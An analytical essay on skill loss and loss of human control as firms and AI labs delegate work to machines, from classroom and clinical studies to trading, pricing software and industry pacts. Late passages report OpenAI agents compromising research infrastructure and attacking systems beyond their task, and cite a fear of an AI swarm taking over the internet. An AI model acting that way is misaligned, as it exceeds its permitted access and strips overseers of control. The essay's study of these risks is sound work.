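Losing a skill takes longer than one session, and the best experiment on it so far tested beginners. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025) reports a trial that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran in a Turkish high school in 2023. Nearly a thousand students attended four maths sessions. After a teacher reviewed the topic, some classes practised with their books, some with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and some with a GPT-4 tutor instructed to give hints designed by teachers and not to give away the answers. All the students then took an exam without AI.

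| Practice with | Practice score, compared with books only | Exam score, compared with books only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guarded tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Because the researchers assigned classes at random, the chatbot very probably caused the lower exam scores. Many students had just asked it for the answers. They did not think they had learned less, so they had no reason to change how they used it. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both tools were a great success. Managers face the same problem in Caosun and Aral's model of skill loss.

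The guarded tutor prevented the loss but did not improve exam results, despite the excellent practice scores. This shows that the harm depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. The biscuit maker could likewise set up its purchasing agent to ask a trainee to choose a supplier before revealing its own choice. That would slow the trainee down, and a firm in a hurry might turn the feature off.

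The students were learning new material, so the trial cannot show how quickly experts lose a skill they already have. It also took place at one school and lasted only a few weeks. At the time, GPT-4 got only about half of the trial's problems right. A current model would give far fewer wrong answers, which would remove one source of confusion but give students even less reason to work out the answers themselves.

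### Did doctors get worse at finding growths?

The best-known evidence about experts comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). It compared colonoscopies at four Polish clinics in the three months before and after they introduced an AI tool that highlights possible growths in the bowel. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a relative drop of about 21% (figures also reported in *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, Communications of the ACM). Removing these growths early can prevent cancer.

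The study covered 795 examinations before the change and 648 afterwards. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone, though its true size could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 10 percentage points. The observational design is a bigger problem, because the researchers compared two periods and AI was not the only thing that changed between them.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, pointed out that the clinics also became much busier. The number of examinations, including those that used AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors may find fewer growths even if they have lost no skill. Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience would lose their skills within three months.

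The examinations that did use AI add to this doubt, because doctors found growths in 25.3% of them, also below the 28.4% from before the clinics had the tool. Perhaps the doctors had lost skill and the AI made up for about half of the loss. Or perhaps something such as a heavier workload or a change in the patients lowered detection in all examinations, and the AI helped a little. Both explanations fit these figures. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but that does not account for workload.

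To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to track detection over the same months at clinics without the AI, to see whether it fell there too. They would also need to follow the doctors for longer. If the drop disappeared after a few weeks of unaided work, that would suggest the doctors had come to expect a prompt, not that they had lost the ability to recognise growths. A loss of that ability would be much harder to reverse.

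Evidence from office work is weaker still. Communications of the ACM describes a 2025 survey by Hank Lee and Microsoft Research in which knowledge workers said that AI made their tasks seem easier, and that they put less effort into solving problems themselves and more into gathering and combining the AI's answers. This fits the idea that people stop practising some skills, but we can't tell from workers' own accounts whether their ability declined. Some may have become better at checking and combining answers.

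These studies make it likely that AI can stop beginners from learning a skill, at least when it gives them the answers. They don't show how fast experts lose a skill or whether they can regain it. They also tested maths and the detection of growths, which are much easier to assess than a buyer's judgement of suppliers.

### What experts expect

Experiments this small cannot show whether a society will lose control, so some researchers have asked experts what they expect. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

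One of the 24 risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy". It covered people delegating key decisions to AI and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control. It also included people feeling disempowered, losing the ability to shape their own lives or becoming mentally weaker. Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they had expertise in, and 127 of the 272 said they had expertise in this one.

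For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations would carry on as before, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Even with these efforts, the average estimated chance of catastrophe was 5% or more for every risk, and above 10% for five of them. Loss of human agency was not among those five, so its estimate was between 5% and about 10%. It was also not among the five most severe risks when the experts assumed that nothing would change.

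Two related risks ranked higher. With no new measures, experts gave an 18.0% chance of catastrophe from AI concentrating power in a few hands, and 16.6% from competition between developers or states. Assuming pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks, their estimates fell to 11% for concentrated power and 7% for competition. These estimates suggest that the risk from competition may be easier to reduce. But Saeri and colleagues did not specify which efforts they meant, so the experts may have had different policies in mind.

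These percentages are easy to misread because "catastrophic" covered events as different as more than a million deaths, global democratic collapse, and a financial loss of over $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. MIT FutureTech, which presents the results online, notes that experts had to rate severity by the highest level that any type of harm reached. A 5% chance of catastrophe from lost human agency therefore covers more than the chance that humanity loses control.

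The experts' reasons varied widely in their comments. One gave loss of human agency a 10% chance of causing catastrophe, or 5% with pragmatic efforts, and mentioned gradual disempowerment. Another feared that people would come to depend on millions of interacting AI agents and be unable to switch them off. A third was thinking of suicides linked to chatbots. At least one expert, commenting on fraud, seems to have used a catastrophe threshold of $20 billion instead of $100 billion. Averaging such answers can hide disagreement about what the question meant.

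Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts. They also note that specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The experts' opinions are also not independent of the arguments they seem to support. Someone who has read about gradual disempowerment and found the argument convincing will rate the risk higher, but that rating is not new evidence that it will happen.

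The survey is more useful for showing who experts think should act. For most risks, they gave the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and considered users and the public most vulnerable. They agreed less about loss of human agency. One expert held users primarily responsible because they choose what to delegate. Another blamed developers because their designs determine how much choice users have. Both experts are partly right if people choose freely at first but find it harder to refuse once their competitors have delegated.

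### What the public wants

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on Pew Research Center surveys of 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts over the following months. In these surveys, 55% of the public and 57% of the experts wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. The experts presumably understood the technology much better, so ignorance alone cannot explain the public's wish for control.

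Opinions may have changed since then, as AI agents have become far more capable and common. It is also unclear what people meant by control. Some may want a way to switch off AI features on their phones, and others may want a say in whether an employer uses AI to judge them. People can also sincerely want more control but be unwilling to pay for it, and so still buy the cheaper biscuits from the firm that automated its purchasing.

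A poll can show what people want but not whether they will get it. Polls could still help test whether competition pushes firms into delegating to machines. Pollsters could ask managers whether they would delegate less if their rivals agreed to do the same, and what they would give up for such an agreement.

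## What happened where machines already make the decisions

Share traders, petrol stations and software firms have already handed machines decisions that people used to make. Their records show who gained, who lost control, and whether anyone could have refused to automate.

### The race to trade first

Until the early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks arranged most trades in financial markets. Computers now arrange nearly all of them, and trading has become cheaper for investors. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) accept that investors gained, but they measure a cost that came with the change.

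Suppose a trading firm in London offers to sell a share at £10.00. A share index then jumps in Chicago, and the London share is now worth £10.01. The firm tries to cancel its offer while other firms try to buy at the old price. They have all seen the same news, so the fastest one wins. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame exchange rules for the race to trade faster. An exchange handles orders one at a time as they arrive, so one firm comes first even if every firm sees the news at the same moment and has the same equipment. Firms therefore spend heavily on microwave links between cities and on computers placed close to the exchange's own.

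An invented example shows why they keep spending. Six firms share $60 million a year from these races, or $10 million each, and a faster link costs $4 million a year. If only one firm buys the link, it wins every race and makes $56 million. If the other five have the link, the sixth makes nothing without it and $6 million with it. So all six buy it, and each makes $6 million instead of $10 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but an agreement not to buy the link would not help investors, who lose $60 million either way.

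Aquilina and colleagues measured the real races using nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in 2015. Unlike ordinary market data, these messages included failed attempts to trade or cancel, so the researchers could see who lost each race as well as who won. Each share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had about one race a minute. Most often, the winner beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a signal, at least 20,000 times as long, so no firm could keep a person in this decision and still compete.

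The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up 22% of trading in these shares and cost other investors about 50p on a £10,000 trade. Six firms won 82% of the races. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that investors would pay 17% less to trade immediately if there were no races. They also estimate that races in share markets worldwide are worth about $5 billion a year, though this is a rough extrapolation from nine weeks of data from one exchange.

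Firms could stay out of the race and survive. A slow firm loses money whenever others race to take one of its offers, but it can cover those losses with the gap between its buying and selling prices. Fast firms don't undercut it, because they would have to give up the chance to pick off other firms' offers in order to offer shares themselves. In London, firms outside the top six had posted 58% of the offers that racers took. Ordinary savers could ignore the race and still trade more cheaply than when people ran the market.

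Budish and colleagues propose ending the race by requiring exchanges to collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then carry them out together at a single price. A lead of a few millionths of a second would hardly ever matter, and firms would have to compete on price. In a letter to an American regulator, they added that this would probably make small, sudden crashes less likely too. But a trading firm cannot make the change alone, and exchanges have little reason to make it because they sell fast connections and data to firms competing on speed. The change also would not put people back in charge of individual trades, since a tenth of a second is too short for a person to react.

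### A crash that separate off-switches made worse

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down over 4% fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, investigated together and published their findings that September.

American regulators found that an investment company had used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. The company had set the program to sell at 9% of the market's recent trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, as instructed. American prosecutors later found that a trader near London had also been placing large orders that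 he meant to cancel, which added to the pressure on prices.

Many trading firms had set their systems to pause after a large price move so that staff could assess the danger. Each pause was a sensible form of human control, but together they removed most of the buyers, and some shares in sound companies sold for a cent.

The futures market began to recover after its exchange halted all trading for five seconds. When a firm pauses its own trading, the market loses a buyer while sellers carry on, but a halt by the exchange stops buyers and sellers alike. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60% away from where they had been moments before.

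Regulators then made halts more common. American exchanges now pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price stays at the limit of a permitted range for 15 seconds. They stop the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, which happened on four days in March 2020. Halts can also do harm. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, which made it hard to tell what some of the funds were worth. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and dropped it within a week, after investors rushed to sell before a halt could prevent them from selling.

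The halts gave people back limited control. Exchange staff and regulators can stop the market, find out what went wrong and undo some of the damage, but machines make the decisions again as soon as trading resumes. Competition had made it impossible for a firm to slow down alone, and only a rule that applied to all firms could slow them down.

Some firms could not even stop their own machines. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital put new software on seven of its eight servers, and old code on the eighth began sending millions of unintended orders. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which spread the fault to them. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes and needed investors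 to rescue it. As Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, a badly controlled machine ruined its owner, but the threat of ruin had not led Knight to build a reliable way to shut it down.

### Petrol stations that stopped undercutting each other

In share trading, the firms harmed each other and took a little from investors. German petrol stations, by contrast, seem to have gained from pricing software, while their customers paid more.

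The software became widely available in Germany around 2017. It learns from a station's sales and its rivals' prices, and its developers say most stations let it run unattended. A law requires German stations to report their prices, so the software can track rivals closely.

An invented example shows how this could weaken competition. Two stations each sell 5,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents a litre, so each makes €500 a day. One cuts its price by a cent, sells 8,000 litres and makes €720. If the rival takes a day to match the cut, the station gains €220 before both return to selling 5,000 litres a day and make €450 each. If the rival's software matches the cut within five minutes, the station gains less than €1 and then makes €50 a day less than before. Neither station then has a reason to cut its price, though nobody made an agreement or told the software to keep prices high.

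In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied whether something like this happened. Stations do not announce when they buy the software, so the researchers looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its prices and how fast it responded to rivals, oil prices and the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures shifted within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

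The stations that adopted the software might have been ones whose profits were about to rise anyway. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from how many stations of the same brand had adopted, since a head office may help to pay for the software. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, put the resulting rise in margins at about 15% in their summary, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Stations without local competitors saw no rise. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40%. If the margin were 10 cents a litre, a 40% rise would add €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

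This pattern suggests that competition weakened. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, it should have helped stations without competitors too. Where all the local stations adopted the software, they also became more likely to respond immediately to a price cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software and could not tell whether neighbouring stations used the same program. Clark and Ershov stress that they know of no direct evidence that any petrol brand or software company acted illegally.

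Adopting harmed drivers, an externality, but it was not a trap for the stations, which had no reason to regret it. It resembles strategic delegation, where owners who compete on price all gain by telling their managers to compete less aggressively. A station could also have refused to adopt, and in an area with two or three stations, one refusal would have been enough to keep margins down. By contrast, a single biscuit maker that refuses to delegate hardly slows the loss of trained buyers. But the station that refused would have given up the higher margin to benefit other stations' customers. Drivers could still go to the cheaper station across the road, but this gave them less influence over prices once neither station tried to undercut the other.

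Firms without the software can also gain. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) found that online retailers with faster pricing technology respond quickly to slower rivals. In its model, all the firms can charge more after only one adopts the better technology, presumably because the slower firms expect it to match any price cut. The German study found no such gain where only some local stations had adopted the software.

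More recent research considers software that sets a different price for each customer. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) models two firms that may accept less accurate predictions if these match their rival's more closely. Firms that build on the same AI model could end up with matching predictions without trying. Customers can also lose when competition is unchanged, because a seller that knew exactly how much each buyer would pay could take the whole benefit of every sale, as PYMNTS's *Between Efficiency and Illegality* explains. Pricing software can also lower prices, for example when a hotel sees early that it will have empty rooms.

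### What competition law can reach

Competition law mainly forbids agreements between rivals, and pricing programs can keep prices high without one. Clark and Ershov write that in most countries a firm that adopts pricing software on its own breaks no competition law. The law offers more grounds for action when rivals send their data to the same supplier.

American landlords have relied on software to recommend rents. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) quotes an executive at a company that sold such software, who said of the software's part in rising rents, "I think it's driving it, quite honestly." A seller may exaggerate what its product can do, but the US Justice Department took the possibility seriously enough to sue the software company RealPage in 2024. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competing landlords' private data to set current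 rents, and to train its models on private data only if it is at least a year old.

Other American authorities have set different limits on pricing software. In August 2025, a federal appeals court ruled against customers of Las Vegas hotels, finding that the hotels had not restrained trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software. Since January 2026, California has banned using shared pricing software as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and pressing other firms to follow the software's recommendations. New York bans software that coordinates rents between landlords.

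In one respect, pricing software is easier to control than a human manager. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could run a pricing program in a simulated market, cut a rival's price and see whether the program retaliates. Nobody can test a manager's intentions this way. So letting machines set prices could give the public more control over those prices, but only if regulators have the right to run such tests and the staff to understand the results.

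### How much firms let AI agents do

The OECD reports that about one in five firms in its member countries used AI in 2025, up from about one in seven the year before. These figures cover any use of AI, so a shop that drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that lets an agent order its stock.

AI agents have spread fastest among programmers. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, Anthropic found that the proportion of projects with signs of coding agents more than doubled between late 2025 and spring 2026.

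Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approval in over 40% of sessions. The study also examined nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of these actions. This share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, so people were less involved in the work that is probably harder to check afterwards. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because the AI that sorted the actions sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. However, some customers may review the finished work where Anthropic cannot see it.

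About 80% of the actions came from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample.

Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff reduced their interventions in Claude Code's work from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because there was less to correct, or because they trusted the agent more and watched it less closely. The rising success rate suggests that the agent's improvement was at least part of the reason.

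### Inside the AI laboratories

AI companies have delegated an unusually large share of their work to machines. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) describes a securities filing in which Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If reviewing one colleague's daily output took an hour in 2024, it would now take more than 45 hours at the same pace. The engineers must therefore skip much of the code, read it far less closely or have machines review it.

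The share of research that Claude leads is a better sign of who shapes that research than the share of code Claude writes, because a person who writes no code can still decide what to build. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the company has also delegated part of the measurement.

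OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that the company's research staff used 3.1 working days of agent time for each working day of their own. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated how often agents finished tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results.

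| Task | Success without help in March | Success without help in October |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did best at monitoring the training of new models, which might seem a natural job for people to keep. They succeeded at 79% of those tasks, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI says that people still set research priorities, judge results and decide whether to release a model. The September report supports part of this, since planning made up very little of what agents produced. Agents had also needed a person's help with more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed.

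There are early signs that some of this delegation could become hard to reverse. Several OpenAI teams used to hold sessions to help researchers with technical problems. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers turned to agents, and one team stopped its sessions to work on other improvements. This saves everyone time, and the team still has its knowledge, but new researchers have fewer chances to learn from the team. When Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, some worried that they needed coding skills to supervise Claude and would lose those skills by relying on it. At the time, more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

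According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not "close the loop", meaning have AI improve AI. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI published its September report on the same weekend that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Pachocki's call is better evidence of competitive pressure than fast adoption alone, because he was asking for a slower pace while his company sped up. Still, a company raising money has an interest in presenting its plans as necessary, and neither company has shown how much business it would lose by delegating less.

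OpenAI has also lost research time because of a failure by its own agents. In July 2026, it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the computer systems on which it develops models. It shut down a service used for training and later restored it with much stricter limits. Training slowed sharply while teams adapted, and the company paused one type of training on its newest models for two weeks. These delays gave OpenAI a selfish reason to tighten its controls, although it did not bear all of the consequences, because the incident also involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff could still stop the system, but only after the agents had got further than anyone intended.

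### Measuring control rather than delegation

Most of these figures measure how much people delegate, but they are weak evidence of whether people could still correct or stop the machine. A company whose AI writes 90% of its code might catch nearly every serious mistake or hardly any.

Even the number of times people interrupt an agent is a poor measure of control. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 50 of every 1,000 turns. One user interrupts 90 turns and catches 20 of the mistakes, while another interrupts 50 and catches 40. The second user has more control despite interrupting less. People also interrupt for reasons other than catching mistakes. In Anthropic's study, 32% of interruptions supplied missing information or corrections, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

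To measure control, researchers would have to test each ability it consists of. They could change an agent's goal and see whether its behaviour changes as intended. They could plant errors in its work, as Yin and colleagues propose for keeping reviewers alert, and count how many errors the reviewers catch. They could also give staff an unannounced order to stop the agent, then record how long this takes, how much of the agent's recent work the staff can undo and whether they can do the job themselves.

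The biscuit maker could switch off its purchasing agent for one week each year. If its buyers took two days to place a normal set of orders in the first year and nine days in the third, the firm would have lost control, even if the agent's purchases had improved. The test would be expensive, and a firm with a bad result would be reluctant to publish it. The figures for AI agents include no such test, while share trading at least has records of real emergencies, such as Knight's 45 minutes.

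Testing one firm at a time would also miss some of the danger. A biscuit maker that passes by hiring temporary purchasing staff might fail if all ten firms had to switch off the same faulty agent in the same week and needed such staff at once. In May 2010, trading firms' own pauses worked as designed, but so many firms paused together that the market ran out of buyers.

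## Attempts to hold back together

Firms that would otherwise hand machines more control than they jointly want could agree to hold back. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups usually fail at this kind of cooperation. A wheat farmer who plants less to raise the price bears the whole cost, and the effect on the price is too small to notice. Every farmer gets the higher price whether or not they helped to raise it, so each leaves the job to the others. Small groups do better, because one member may gain enough to act alone and members notice when somebody stops contributing. This is why, in the earlier example, three biscuit makers held back unprompted and ten did not. Olson thought large groups need compulsion, or a benefit that only contributors receive. American farm organisations attracted members partly by offering them insurance.

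Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, looked for groups that had succeeded anyway. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described about 100 fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who had quarrelled over the best fishing spots. They listed the spots, drew lots for them each September and moved along one spot every day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. Cheating was hard because a cheat would meet the fisher whose turn it was at that spot. In the Swiss village of Törbel, an official fined farmers who grazed too many cows on the common pasture, and kept half of each fine.

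In Ostrom's cases, the groups that lasted had clear membership, monitoring, and penalties that began small and grew with repeated offences. Their governments also let them make their own rules. Most of the cases were communities whose members expected to live beside each other for decades, which is not true of technology companies.

By these standards, the companies that develop AI should find it easier to hold back than the firms that use it. About half a dozen companies build the leading American models, and they watch each other's releases closely, whereas millions of firms might delegate work to those models. But slower development would mainly give people more time to learn how to supervise the next model. It would not stop a biscuit maker from handing its purchasing to one that already exists.

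### One company slows down

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He presented the delay as a first step towards rules that should eventually bind every leading developer (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic mainly wanted the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. According to Lotz (2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), no security incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones.

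Two months earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had given two reasons for slowing down. Amodei argued first that AI had advanced drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second reason was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei dismissed earlier calls for a pause because researchers could have learned little from the weak models of 2023, but argued that they could learn a great deal from today's models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

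Critics doubt that Anthropic's measures will gain nearly that much time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, notes that the company's research continues during the delay, but suspects the estimate is slightly too low.

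The 14-day wait may matter more if Anthropic keeps to it. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. The effect is limited because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the same AI Futures model and have wide margins of error, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

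Amodei rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", because it would give up great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing to it.

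A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) explained why a worried company might still refuse to stop alone. Suppose its leaders believe that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if they build it quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone then lowers the chance of a good outcome, even if a joint slowdown would raise it above 80%. This reasoning is sound, but the leaders of every company can use it. At most one company can be the most careful, but if the leaders of each believe it is theirs, they will all keep racing.

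Amodei answers that restraint can spread by example, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks its recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and Amodei reports that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. If holding back wins a firm enough good staff and customers, it benefits the firm even when rivals do not hold back, and the firms are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei admits that Anthropic has most influence when it leads, and that a leader speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this strategy encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices.

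Outsiders also need a way to tell whether a delay is real. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, much like the supervisors some bank regulators place inside banks. These evaluators could check what the company did with its computers in December. But the only penalty for a false claim would be damage to Anthropic's reputation.

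### When restraint looks like a cartel

Many people inside the leading companies say they would prefer a slower race. In July 2026, senior employees of several of them signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called for government help. OpenAI supported an open letter by employees of the leading AI companies, and predicted in its statement that AI might one day advance so fast that the world would need to slow it down (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). People in a prisoner's dilemma would say such things, but so would people who wanted to appear responsible without giving anything up, although the employees were criticising a race that pays their salaries.

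Amodei's September essay proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind all responded favourably on the same day. Within a week, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots had sued. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that they accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of breaking the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. The subscribers want an injunction and three times their losses.

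The complaint relies on executives' public statements rather than leaked emails, and describes a deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that there was no need to wait for one, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver proves the companies knew the risk, and that Altman's reply proves they went ahead anyway.

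According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself and object only to an agreement to do so. They do not claim that the danger is invented, and they would also accept regulation or a government exemption. Without either, a company could slow down only on its own, which competition discourages.

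The law is right to treat such agreements with suspicion, because a cartel of AI companies would also agree to improve its products more slowly. Its members could spend less on research while charging the same prices, and the leading company would keep its lead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse". The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that sought safety rules and an exemption at the same time. But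 a company that did want a slower race, and expected no law soon, would ask for both.

In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust specialists for their views. Most opposed an exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from the authorities, such as letters telling companies in advance whether a plan is acceptable. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for rules that restrict competition. Another cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers ban competitive bidding in the name of public safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

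In Ostrom's terms, the companies are a small, clearly defined group and could monitor each other through outside evaluators, but no government lets them make their own rules. The fishers of Alanya also restricted competition among themselves, but they did it to share a fishing ground. AI companies would be restricting what their customers can buy, so the public has a stronger claim to a say. A government could give the public that say by setting the limit itself, as regulators did when they imposed trading halts on every firm in the market.

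### Six signatures at the White House

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reported that the signatories called it "morally binding" and that it leaves room for Congress to legislate later. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

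The accord covers how companies should check their work but not how fast they may go. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Outsiders can at least check whether the six companies meet their deadlines. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the companies must set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should test. Auditors who want to keep the companies as clients will also have a reason to be lenient.

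A company that missed these dates would be embarrassed but not fined. Embarrassment may be enough to make companies comply while the White House is watching and the promises are easy to keep. An audit costs a large AI company far less than a delayed model, so compliance in January will not show that the six would keep a more expensive promise.

### The duty to let a human intervene

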